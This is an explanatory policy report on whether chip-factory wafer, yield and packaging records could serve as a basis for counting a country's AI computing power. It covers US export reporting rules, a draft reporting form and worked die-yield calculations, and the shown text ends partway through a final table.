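# Wafer production records at domestic chip factories as a basis for counting AI computing power

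## How an AI chip is made and what the factory records

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. It records how many wafers it processes, which product each wafer carries and how many working chips come out. The chips that train and run AI models begin in fabs, so a government could require the fabs on its territory to report these figures and use them to estimate how much AI computing power the country produces and, with further data, how much it holds. The figures could also support a declaration to other states under an international agreement on AI. No general system of this kind exists. Whether one could work depends first on what the records contain, which depends on how companies make the chips.

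An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a packaged chip for training or running AI models. It combines logic silicon, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply the logic with data. Several companies usually share the work. A chip designer such as Nvidia designs the circuit, and a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces it. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

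### From blank wafer to tested die

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank wafer enters the line. Advanced fabs use 300-millimetre wafers and move them in lots, usually of 25, that share a carrier. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and add a light-sensitive coating. A lithography scanner then projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto the coating, and etching removes the film wherever the developed coating leaves it bare. The fab repeats this cycle, with polishing, cleaning and inspection in between, until the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles of circuitry, called dies.

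The fab's manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks production, records every step. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) uses such a log from a commercial line at Seagate, the disk-drive maker. The log covers 22 lots over 61 days in the summer of 2025 and has 10,865 records of 40 columns each. Each record covers one lot at one step and gives the time the lot spent on the machine, in the queue, on hold and in rework. The median route had 646 steps. Lots took 23 days on average, ranging from about 10 to 46, and only a fifth of that time was processing.

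Seagate's line uses older 200-millimetre wafers and does not make AI chips, so its times do not apply to an advanced logic fab, but its log is still a fair guide to the kind of record a fab keeps. It also suggests that access could be a problem, because the research data omit product details, recipes and yield statistics under a confidentiality agreement, and a count of computing power would need the product details and yields. In 4% of records the component times did not add up to the total, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to missing or late entries. These timing errors are little evidence of errors in wafer counts, but they show that records can be wrong even at a working factory with no reason to hide anything.

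Advanced logic takes much longer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 account from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, which put fabrication at roughly 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The paper treats these figures as historical orders of magnitude, and they are not measurements of today's fabs. At these durations, a factory counts a wafer as completed three months or more after counting it as started, and a wafer scrapped in between appears only in the count of starts.

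The next step is wafer testing. Probes touch the contacts of each die while a tester runs signals through it, and the results are recorded in a wafer map, a grid that marks each die as good or bad. The share of dies that pass is called the die yield. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that yields for advanced processes are 50 to 85%, and lower for larger dies. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Epoch estimates that testing and cutting together take one to four weeks.

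Wafer maps have a common format, the E142 standard from the industry association SEMI. According to documentation from Critical Manufacturing, a supplier of factory software, an E142 file can hold the test result for each die, an identifier for each position, and a transfer map that links a die's place on one carrier to its place on the next. In principle, a packager could use these records to trace a finished accelerator back to a spot on a particular wafer. However, Sun notes in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the test equipment and its recipe and probably do not match those of the E142 map. This mismatch does not affect the total count of good dies, but someone would have to convert the coordinates to trace a single die.

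### Packaging, final test and delivery

In advanced packaging, a plant places working logic dies beside HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. According to Epoch, virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM separately.

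The packager's records count dies and memory stacks coming in, finished packages going out, and scrap. Scrap matters because a good die is lost when its package fails. Packaging also determines which product a die becomes. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nvidia's H100 and H200 each contain one GH100 logic die, but the H100 has five HBM stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced kind. A fab's count of good GH100 dies therefore gives a sound figure for arithmetic capacity but doesn't show how many became H100s and how many became H200s.

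Packaging, final assembly and final test take about eight weeks in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, with a range of 8 to 14. It gives 12 weeks for the same lag in its FAQ, so the figure is a working assumption and not an industry-wide measurement.

Together, the estimates imply that an accelerator ships about half a year after its wafer enters the fab. A lot that enters an advanced fab in the first week of January would leave it between mid-April and late May, and the accelerators would ship between late June and early August. They then go to server makers, cloud companies or other buyers before reaching a data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, is meant to count chips when they are ready to install. According to its documentation, bringing them online can take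 additional time.

### Who holds which record

An AI chip's designer, foundry, packager and data-center owner are usually different firms, although TSMC both fabricates and packages chips for many customers. The US export rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) addresses foundries and outsourced assembly and test companies as separate businesses. Each firm keeps the records it needs for its own part of the process, in its own units.

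| Record | Usual holder | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-tracking log | Foundry | Lots and wafers at each step | How many dies work |
| Wafer map | Foundry or test company | Good and bad dies by position | Whether a good die ended up in a working package |
| Packaging records | Foundry or outside packager | Dies and memory in, packages out, scrap | Who bought the accelerator |
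| Inventory and sales ledger | Chip designer or its manufacturing partner | Accelerators by model, customer and value | Resale and later movement |
| Asset register | Data-center owner | Installed machines | Who rents them |

Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* distinguishes internal traceability, which follows a product through one factory, from external traceability, which follows it between companies. External traceability is the hard part of counting compute. SEMI's format lets sites exchange substrate maps, as Sun describes in *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated*, but no single record follows a chip from the wafer to the user.

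Ownership of an unfinished chip varies by company. A die enters Nvidia's books as work in process when Nvidia receives it from TSMC. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of work in process and another $8.8 billion of finished goods, both valued at production cost and covering all its business lines. Epoch AI has to convert these figures into numbers of chips. It notes that Google and Amazon hold no finished-chip inventory because the partners that manage their production hold it. A regulator that asked every chip designer the same question about its inventory would therefore find Nvidia's chips but miss Google's.

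Factory and sales records can also differ even when both are accurate. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 accelerators. Factory records would list those chips as good output, but sales records would not include them. Adding records together can instead count the same chips twice. Epoch leaves AMD's work in process out of its estimate for this reason, since most of those chips appear in the next quarter's shipments.

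### Two units of computing power

A wafer count says nothing about computing power until someone attaches a performance figure to each chip. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

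TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

TPP can be added up across chips. Under the export regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, licence applicants sum the TPP of every integrated circuit in an export item, and a national total could be calculated the same way.

The second unit, the H100-equivalent, is easier to picture. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Nvidia's later B200 comes out at about 2.53. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates sales of 520,940 B200s:

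520,940 × 2.53 ≈ 1.32 million H100-equivalents

For most chips the two units give similar rankings, because a chip usually performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. One exception is Nvidia's B300. IFP credits it with three times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is one and a half times as high when calculated with 4 bits (3 × ½). A reporting form would have to specify the number format, or two honest companies could report different totals for the same shipment. Both units are based on specification sheets, and actual performance on AI work can fall well short of the specified figures.

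### Production and stock

The B200 figure is a flow, the computing power that reached the market in three months. A country's compute stock is the total computing power of the accelerators on its territory at a given date. Production and imports increase the stock, while exports, breakage and retirement reduce it.

Published world totals of AI computing power approximate the stock in service. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 8, 2026. This total adds up sales without explicitly deducting chips that have gone out of service. Epoch thinks the omission has little effect because recent shipments make up most of the total. For a single country's total, the larger problem is that sales figures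 do not show where buyers installed the chips.

Fast growth makes the gap between flow and stock, and between one stage of production and the next, larger than it would be in a mature industry. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If wafer starts grow at that pace and accelerators ship 24 to 30 weeks after their wafers start, the wafers starting this week will yield roughly 1.7 to 2 times the computing power of the accelerators shipping this week. Confusing the two figures would cause an error of nearly a factor of two, even if every recorded number were correct.

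### The case for counting at the factory

Few places can make advanced logic chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, observes that TSMC makes almost all of them and that three firms make all the HBM, and concludes that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. Epoch's central estimate gives TSMC 90% of the world's capacity at the 5-nanometre generation and below. Finished accelerators are far more numerous than the factories that make them, and they go to buyers in many countries, so anyone counting them later has to find them first. Epoch's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 alone add up to about 2.7 million units from five designers.

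Several proposals build on this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that manufacturers report volumes, specifications and sales to an international body that could carry out surprise audits. A factory count would also replace much of the inference in outside estimates, which start largely from company revenue. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

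Raw wafer totals are a weaker basis for counting AI computing power than counts by product. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. The same designers used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A count of advanced wafers that doesn't identify products would therefore mostly measure chips for phones and computers. To count AI chips, either the fab has to identify the product on each wafer, or the count has to include the packaging plant, which may be in another country.

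Domestic production records also miss chips made abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, and adds that many of these systems serve remote users, so a machine's location does not show who uses it. Most of the advanced chips in these systems come from fabs in Taiwan. Reports from American fabs can cover only chips whose production starts in the United States, and the United States would need import records for the rest. A country without an advanced fab could not count any of its accelerators from domestic factory records.

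## What chip factories must report today, and what a compute count would need

The closest existing law to a factory count of AI chips is section 743.9 of the US Export Administration Regulations, *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added the section in January 2025 because buyers in China were using intermediaries and shell companies to get restricted chips. BIS wrote it to vet customers, and it would be a poor measure of computing power. But it shows that a government can make foundries report regularly by customer and product, and some of its definitions could work unchanged in a broader form.

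### Who reports, and what

The reporting duty falls on the "front-end fabricator", a company that provides wafer fabrication as a service, which in practice means a foundry. It covers chips that the foundry makes for an "authorised" designer. For now, that designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country listed in the regulations, and no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The designer must also agree to give the foundry the information the report requires. BIS chose foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while far more companies design or package them.

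Each report identifies the foundry and gives the designer's name, address and contact person. For each category of controlled chip sold to that designer during the quarter, the foundry enters the chip's designer, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold. It also attaches answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether it shares an address with a military facility, and whether it is paying more than the market price. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it must investigate before going ahead with the order.

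The four reporting periods run from February to April, May to July, August to October and November to January, and each report is due within 30 days. Foundries may send reports by email, and the regulation prescribes no file format. The first period started on January 15, 2025, according to the regulation, but on January 31 according to the explanatory text that BIS published with it. If two foundries followed different dates, their production counts would cover different periods, though a two-week difference hardly matters for vetting customers.

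BIS expected the reports and the related applications to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. That looks low for a questionnaire that requires looking up a customer's corporate records and ownership.

### Which chips the rule catches

The reports cover chips in export category 3A090.a. A chip falls in this category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high TPP for its die area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold.

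A foundry often cannot work out a chip's TPP. According to BIS, customers may misstate it, contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and the file is hard to interpret. BIS therefore requires a foundry or packager to presume that any logic chip it wants to ship is a controlled data-center chip if the chip was made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. Controlled data-center chips need a licence or an exception for any destination.

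There are three ways to rebut the presumption. An approved or authorised designer can supply a datasheet showing performance below the limits. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Any of the 24 packaging and test companies on a BIS list can attest to the same. For packages without HBM, the ceiling is 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028.

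The limit applies to the combined transistor count of all the advanced logic dies in a package. A company can estimate each die's count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 180 square millimetres has about 18 billion transistors and is within the limit, but a package with two of them has about 36 billion and exceeds it. This method tends to overstate the count, so in close cases the company may run design software on the layout file instead.

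For a compute count, this is the most useful part of the rule. The foundry knows the process and the die area without asking the customer, so it can screen chips by facts that a dishonest designer cannot easily misrepresent. However, a transistor count alone can't identify AI accelerators, because some large laptop and server processors exceed 30 billion transistors too. The foundry also doesn't know how many dies will end up in a package that another company assembles.

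### What the reports leave out

Sales to "approved" designers are exempt from reporting. BIS named 33 of these companies when it issued the rule, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Broadcom, Microsoft and Meta. These companies design most of the world's AI accelerators. BIS designed the reports to cover companies that were not on the list, so a total calculated from them would miss nearly all the AI computing power that American designers order. BIS can impose reporting on approved designers that raise security concerns, but only one company at a time.

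The reports also appear to exclude sales from a US fab to a US customer inside the United States. The paragraph on reporting periods limits each report to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, although the section's opening paragraph ties the duty to production, which might suggest that every sale counts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security definitions, an export leaves the United States, a reexport moves between two foreign countries, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The same regulations also state that shipments between US states are none of these, and the bureau's guidance confirms that an in-country transfer happens outside the United States.

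Wafers that leave an Arizona fab for a packager in Arizona would therefore go unreported, but they would count as an export if they went to Taiwan for packaging. A sale between two companies in Taiwan can also count if the chips fall under US rules because they were made with American technology. The rules can thus cover sales abroad while missing domestic shipments that a count of domestic production would need to include.

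The reports also lack information that a compute count would need. The foundry reports a quantity sold, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that means wafers, dies or packaged chips. It doesn't require foundries to report wafer starts, completed wafers, yields, scrap or stock, so officials see output only once the foundry has sold it. It also doesn't require a TPP figure or a destination. Manufacturers that make chips to their own designs seem to be exempt, because BIS describes front-end fabricators as making chips designed by another party.

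### The extended deadline

The reports will probably cover even less in future, as designers lose authorised status. Under the original rule, a designer could remain authorised after April 13, 2026 only if it had applied for approved status, and then only for 180 days from its application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the last day would lose authorised status on June 29, 2027.

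BIS estimates that the extension will add 20 approved designers. Each designer drops out of the foundry's reports once it is approved, so the reports cover less as approvals increase. The reporting duty seems to have still been in force in the summer of 2026, since CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, an unofficial copy of the questionnaire, was listed as current on August 6.

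### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry by revenue, filed seven comments on the foundry provisions in March 2025. Its complaints were about the presumption, and none of the comments asked BIS to drop or change the quarterly reports.

It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, because they are far below the level of concern, and to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the wafer surface even during production. It also pointed out that when neither the foundry nor an approved designer can vouch for a chip, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the wafer, but at that stage the packager has not yet seen the product and can only attest to a plan.

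The association also asked BIS for two exemptions that matter directly for a production count. One was for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, and the other was for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If BIS wanted a limit, the association suggested 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each shared run.

These are reasonable requests for export licensing, since small numbers of prototypes don't threaten anyone, but a compute count would need stricter terms. Even if each die were as powerful as an H100, 600 of them would be negligible compared with the world total. But the proposed limit applies to each run, so a customer that joined a run every week could collect 31,200 dies in a year. An annual limit per customer would fix this.

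The April 2026 rule changed the deadline and nothing else in the regulation, so it granted none of these requests.

### The H200 capacity certificate

A later export rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, refers to factory capacity itself. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026, BIS reviews applications to sell certain accelerators to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

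The exporter must provide "necessary supporting data" and certify that the exports will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that they will not divert global foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips of a similar or more advanced generation for users in the United States. The total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP of the same product already shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS says it will routinely check the certificates by any method it finds appropriate.

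Sales records can support the 50% limit. If an exporter has delivered 800,000 units for use in the United States, it may send up to 400,000 to China and Macau. But sales records may not show which units were "for end use in the United States", because accelerators often go first to server makers or cloud companies, and the designer may not know where they end up.

The promise about foundry capacity is much harder to support, because it concerns what the foundry would otherwise have made. Suppose a designer starts 18,000 wafers a month for US customers and 2,000 for an export product. If the next month's figures are 15,000 and 5,000, the designer may have moved capacity to the export product, or US orders may have fallen. To tell which, BIS would need the designer's wafer starts by product and month, its backlog of US orders with promised and actual delivery dates, and its stock of finished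 chips. The stock matters because chips sold from it use no new capacity unless the designer replaces them.

Even that might not be enough, because the certificate isn't limited to AI chips or to the exporter's own products. Read literally, it also covers extra export wafers that displace another company's phone chips bound for American buyers. Nvidia cannot see other companies' orders on a TSMC line, so only the foundry could provide the data. The most useful evidence would be a monthly statement from the foundry listing its total capacity at each process generation and its wafer starts by customer and product.

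Wafer starts may also be the wrong thing to check, because Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators use little of TSMC's advanced logic capacity but most of its CoWoS packaging capacity. An extra H200 is therefore more likely to take a packaging slot or memory stacks from another accelerator than to take wafers from it. The rule doesn't define foundry capacity, so it is unclear whether the term includes packaging. The separate promise not to delay US orders would cover such a case, but wafer records alone would not show it.

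### A draft reporting form

The form below would cover what section 743.9 leaves out. A fab would complete one for each die design each quarter. The entries are invented.

| Field | What the company enters | Example | Who has the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Designer, die name, TPP of the finished chip and dies per chip | Designer A, die A1, TPP 15,800, one die | Designer |
| Process | Process generation and fab site | 5-nanometre class, site 1 | Fab |
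| Wafer starts | Wafers that entered the line | 12,000 | Fab |
| Completed wafers | Wafers that finished the last fabrication step | 10,500 | Fab |
| Good dies | Dies that passed the wafer test, by grade | 420,000 | Fab or test company |
| Scrap | Wafers lost in the line and good dies lost later | 300 wafers, 2,000 dies | Fab or test company |
| Stock on hand | Wafers in the line and good dies in store, at the start and end of the quarter | 13,000 to 14,200 wafers; 50,000 to 68,000 dies | Whoever physically holds them |
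| Recipient | Company that receives the dies and company that ordered them | 400,000 dies to packager B for designer A | Fab |
| Destination | Country of the first delivery | 300,000 to Taiwan, 100,000 within the United States | Fab |

The figures have to add up:

Wafers: 13,000 + 12,000 − 10,500 − 300 = 14,200

Dies: 50,000 + 420,000 − 400,000 − 2,000 = 68,000

The **product** field separates AI chips from the rest of the fab's output. The fab knows the die by its part number, but the designer has to supply its total processing performance (TPP). The export rules already settle which number format to use. If a chip's TPP differs across number lengths, the highest value counts, and speedups from skipping zeros in the data don't. The drawback is commercial, since officials would learn about a product months before its launch. The designer could use a code name until then, as long as it kept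 the same one in every report.

Reporting the process takes a fab almost no effort, because it always knows which process it is running. Officials can then compare reported wafer starts with the known capacity of a line. The site matters because a company such as TSMC has fabs in several countries, and only wafers made in the reporting country count toward its domestic production.

Wafer starts give the earliest warning, about half a year before the accelerators ship. The production-tracking software already records them, so reporting them mainly requires writing one query. The definition needs some care, because fabs also run test wafers and sometimes reassign a lot to another product. Test wafers should appear as a single total for the site, so that the product lines and the site total still match.

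**Completed wafers** are a more reliable measure of output than wafer starts, since some wafers are never finished. The form has to define when a wafer counts as complete. The end of the last fabrication step, before the wafer test, is a sensible choice because the wafer may go to another company at that point.

**The number of good dies** is closer to computing power than any other field in the form. It is also the most sensitive field, because dividing it by the number of completed wafers shows how well the process is working, which a foundry would not want a competitor to know. Designers sell partly defective dies as slower products with some of the circuitry switched off, so the form should separate the grades. If a company abroad tests the dies, the fab may not have the number, and the regulator would have to get it from the designer.

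Scrap accounts for the difference between what enters a factory and what comes out. Factories already track it to control costs, so reporting it would take little extra work. A careless definition of scrap would do more harm than no definition, because one company might list slow but working dies as scrap while another lists them as good.

The **stock on hand** field covers chips that a company has made but not sold, such as the H20s that Nvidia wrote down in 2025. An official checking an H200 certificate would also want to see this stock. Whoever physically holds the dies should report them, since companies differ in when they take ownership.

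**Recipient.** Section 743.9 already makes the foundries it covers name the customer, so this field would require little new from them. Naming the packager too would let officials compare the dies it receives with the dies the fab sent. The customer's name alone can mislead. For example, dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, reportedly ended up in a Huawei accelerator.

**Destination.** Exporters already give the destination of most controlled shipments in their customs filings, so this field would add work mainly for domestic deliveries. However, the fab knows only where it sends the dies. In the example, 300,000 dies go to Taiwan for packaging, and the finished accelerators could then go to Texas, Japan or anywhere else.

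### Thresholds, frequency and the choice of reporting company

A threshold based on process generation would be easy to apply, but most of the reports would concern products other than AI chips. A TPP threshold would pick out the right chips but rely on the designer's word. Using both kinds of threshold is probably best. Every fab at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below would report its total wafer starts and completed wafers, broken down only by process. It would complete the full form for any die that goes into a package with HBM or with 30 billion transistors or more. If a designer then passed off an accelerator die as a phone chip, its wafers would still appear in the site total.

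Small dies are difficult to handle because an exemption for dies with fewer than 10 billion transistors would also cover four 9-billion-transistor dies that together make a 36-billion-transistor package. The Semiconductor Industry Association was willing to limit its proposed exemption to chips without HBM or direct links between dies, and the form could adopt the same condition.

Memory makers should complete a similar form for HBM, because the supply of HBM stacks limits how many logic dies can be used in accelerators. The export rules already define HBM by a bandwidth threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so the form doesn't need a new definition.

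Quarterly reports would be enough for a national total if they broke the figures down by month. Computing power sold grows by about 35% in three months at Epoch AI's estimated rate, so a quarterly total goes out of date fast. Monthly figures would also let officials add up whichever months match the import statistics, even where the calendars differ. Anyone checking an H200 certificate needs monthly figures too, since a quarterly sum could hide a shift of capacity from one product to another.

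The fab's operator should be legally responsible for the report, whoever owns the fab, because fabs are few and have fixed addresses. The operator would pass on the designer's TPP figure under the designer's own signature, and separate test companies and packagers would file the information only they have. Putting the whole duty on designers would reduce the number of sensitive files in circulation, but many designers are based abroad, and they don't run the machines that generate the wafer records.

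### Legal powers to compel the reports

Section 743.9 rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue rules without advance public notice and reach chips made abroad with American technology. However, the power that BIS cites covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, none of which includes a sale between two companies in the United States. The act also allows the Commerce Secretary to demand information from companies, but the BIS regulation describes that power in connection with activities abroad. BIS could argue that it needs domestic production data to enforce its export limits, and the H200 certificate would be its best example. A company that sells only in the United States would have a fair case against that argument.

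Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a more direct route. It lets the president collect information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, by subpoena if necessary, and BIS has used it for compulsory surveys of manufacturers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same act to require ongoing reports from developers of large models, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had set Section 705 to expire on September 30, 2025, so a reporting duty based on it would depend on renewal.

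The Census Bureau can also require companies to answer economic surveys, and by law it can use their answers only for statistics. That limit would suit a published national total, and companies might answer more openly because of it, but export officials could not use the individual reports to check a certificate.

Whichever power the government used, the Paperwork Reduction Act would apply. Under the Act, the government cannot penalise companies for ignoring a federal form unless the form has a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. In 2021, the Commerce Department sent chipmakers a voluntary questionnaire.

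Other governments would need powers of their own. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission to demand information about production capacity, but only once EU governments have declared a semiconductor crisis, so a routine count there would need a new law. A new law would also be the safest basis for a count in the United States. The US law could cover domestic sales, remove the exemption for approved designers and require the designer, the test company and the packager to supply information the fab doesn't have.

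## Turning wafer counts into chips and computing power

Officials can turn a count of completed wafers into an estimate of computing power with a chain of multiplications. For one chip design, the chain is:

Accelerators = completed wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Computing power = accelerators × performance per accelerator

Engineers who model chip costs use nearly the same chain. In *Chiplet Actuary*, Feng and Ma (2022) calculate the overall yield of a single-die chip by multiplying the shares that survive wafer processing, die testing, packaging and final test. A count that starts from completed wafers can leave out the wafer processing yield. In this report, packaging yield includes the final test.

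Epoch AI estimates how many wafers designers must have used by dividing estimated accelerator sales by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. Officials with factory records could instead multiply wafer counts by the same factors to estimate how many accelerators were made, without needing a sales estimate.

Epoch AI's dies-per-wafer figure already accounts for the number of dies in each accelerator, so it is about 30 for a chip with two large dies, while the fab's own records show 60. Either convention works, but dividing 30 by two again would halve the total.

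The chip's design fixes three of the factors: dies per wafer, dies per accelerator and performance. The two yields change from month to month, and companies keep them secret. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from these yields.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some positions at the rim hold only part of a die. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, estimate the number of whole dies as:

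N = π(D/2)² ÷ A − πD ÷ √(2A)

D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the partial dies at the rim, calculated as the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. The result is rounded down to a whole number.

Nvidia's GH100, the logic die in the H100, measures 814 square millimetres. On a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 dies. But fabs cannot use the outermost ring of the wafer, and Epoch AI assumes a loss of 3 millimetres at the edge. With a usable diameter of 294 millimetres, the formula gives 83.4 − 22.9, or 60 dies.

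Street width and die shape matter less. A die calculator from TechInsights, a chip analysis company, lets users set the width of the "street" that the saw cuts along, and a street of 0.1 millimetres lowers the result for GH100 from 60.5 to 60.0. For die shape, De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several formulas with exact counts for dies of different areas and proportions, and published coefficients that make the formulas accurate enough.

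A fab doesn't need these formulas, because it knows exactly how many dies it prints on each wafer. It could report the number once for each design. The formulas are mainly useful to people outside the fab for checking whether a reported number is plausible.

Positions near the rim also tend to produce fewer working dies. In *Radial yield variations in semiconductor wafers*, Ferris-Prabhu, Smith and colleagues (1987) found that yield began to fall about 10 millimetres from the edge and dropped steeply in the last 5. They saw this in several products, two technologies and two wafer sizes. Their measurements are nearly 40 years old, so the distances may not apply to a modern fab. If they do, the affected ring covers 13% of a 300-millimetre wafer.

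A company's yield depends on which positions on the wafer it counts as dies. Suppose a wafer has 60 positions, of which 42 produce good dies and six at the rim never work. A company that counts all 60 has a yield of 70%, while one that leaves out the six at the rim has 54 dies per wafer and a yield of 78%. Both get 42 good dies, but an official who multiplied the first company's 60 dies by the second company's 78% would calculate 47.

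### A simple model of defects

People outside a foundry rarely see its yields, so they estimate them from the density of defects. The simplest model is:

Die yield = e^(−A × D₀)

Here A is the die's area in square centimetres and D₀ is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula comes from dividing the die into a very large number of tiny squares, each with a very small chance of a defect. If defects fall independently, the chance that no square has one is e^(−AD₀), where AD₀ is the average number of fatal defects per die. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes this step as replacing a binomial distribution with a Poisson distribution.

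GH100 has an area of 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.814 defects, and the model gives a yield of e^(−0.814), or 44%. A die half that size would yield 67%, and one of 16 square centimetres would yield 20%. Designers now build large accelerators from two or more dies partly for this reason and partly because lithography scanners limit the size of a single die.

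In practice, defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. A wafer with 60 GH100 dies and 0.1 defects per square centimetre has about 49 defects on its dies. If they fall at random, about 27 dies escape. If several defects land on the same die, more of the others survive. The usual correction adds a clustering parameter, α:

Die yield = (1 + A × D₀ ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering. With α = 2, the yield in the example rises from 44% to 51%, which gives about 30 good dies per wafer. According to *Statistical Yield Modeling*, clustering practically disappears once α exceeds 4 or 5. The two formulas then give almost the same answer.

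| Defects per cm² | Simple model | Clustered model, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 69% |
| 0.09 | 48% | 54% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 51% |
| 0.13 | 35% | 43% |

The defect density matters more than the choice of formula. Feng and Ma use 0.13 for the early period of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, while *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) uses 0.09 for 7-nanometre technology in general. For a die as large as GH100, the simple model gives yields of 35% and 48% at these densities. Neither density comes from a foundry, and Feng and Ma describe theirs as speculation based on public data.

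Making more wafers doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Du and colleagues draw one defect density at random from a plausible range and apply it to every wafer in the batch. If that density is wrong, it shifts the chip count in the same direction for every wafer, so the total error grows with the number of wafers.

### 10,000 wafers, worked through

In this illustrative example, a fab completes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies of 814 square millimetres on each, or 600,000 dies in total. The die yields come from Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85%. The example uses a packaging yield of 97%, which is within Epoch AI's range of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the version of TSMC's packaging used for the H100.

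At a die yield of 70%:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 × 0.97 ÷ 1 ≈ 407,000 accelerators

If each accelerator is an H100, this is also the number of H100-equivalents. The table repeats the calculation for an accelerator modelled on Nvidia's B200, which has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and counts as about 2.53 H100-equivalents. Both calculations use 60 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97%, so that only the design differs.

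| Die yield | Good dies | Single-die accelerators (equal to H100-equivalents) | Two-die accelerators | H100-equivalents from two-die accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300,000 | 291,000 | 145,500 | 368,000 |
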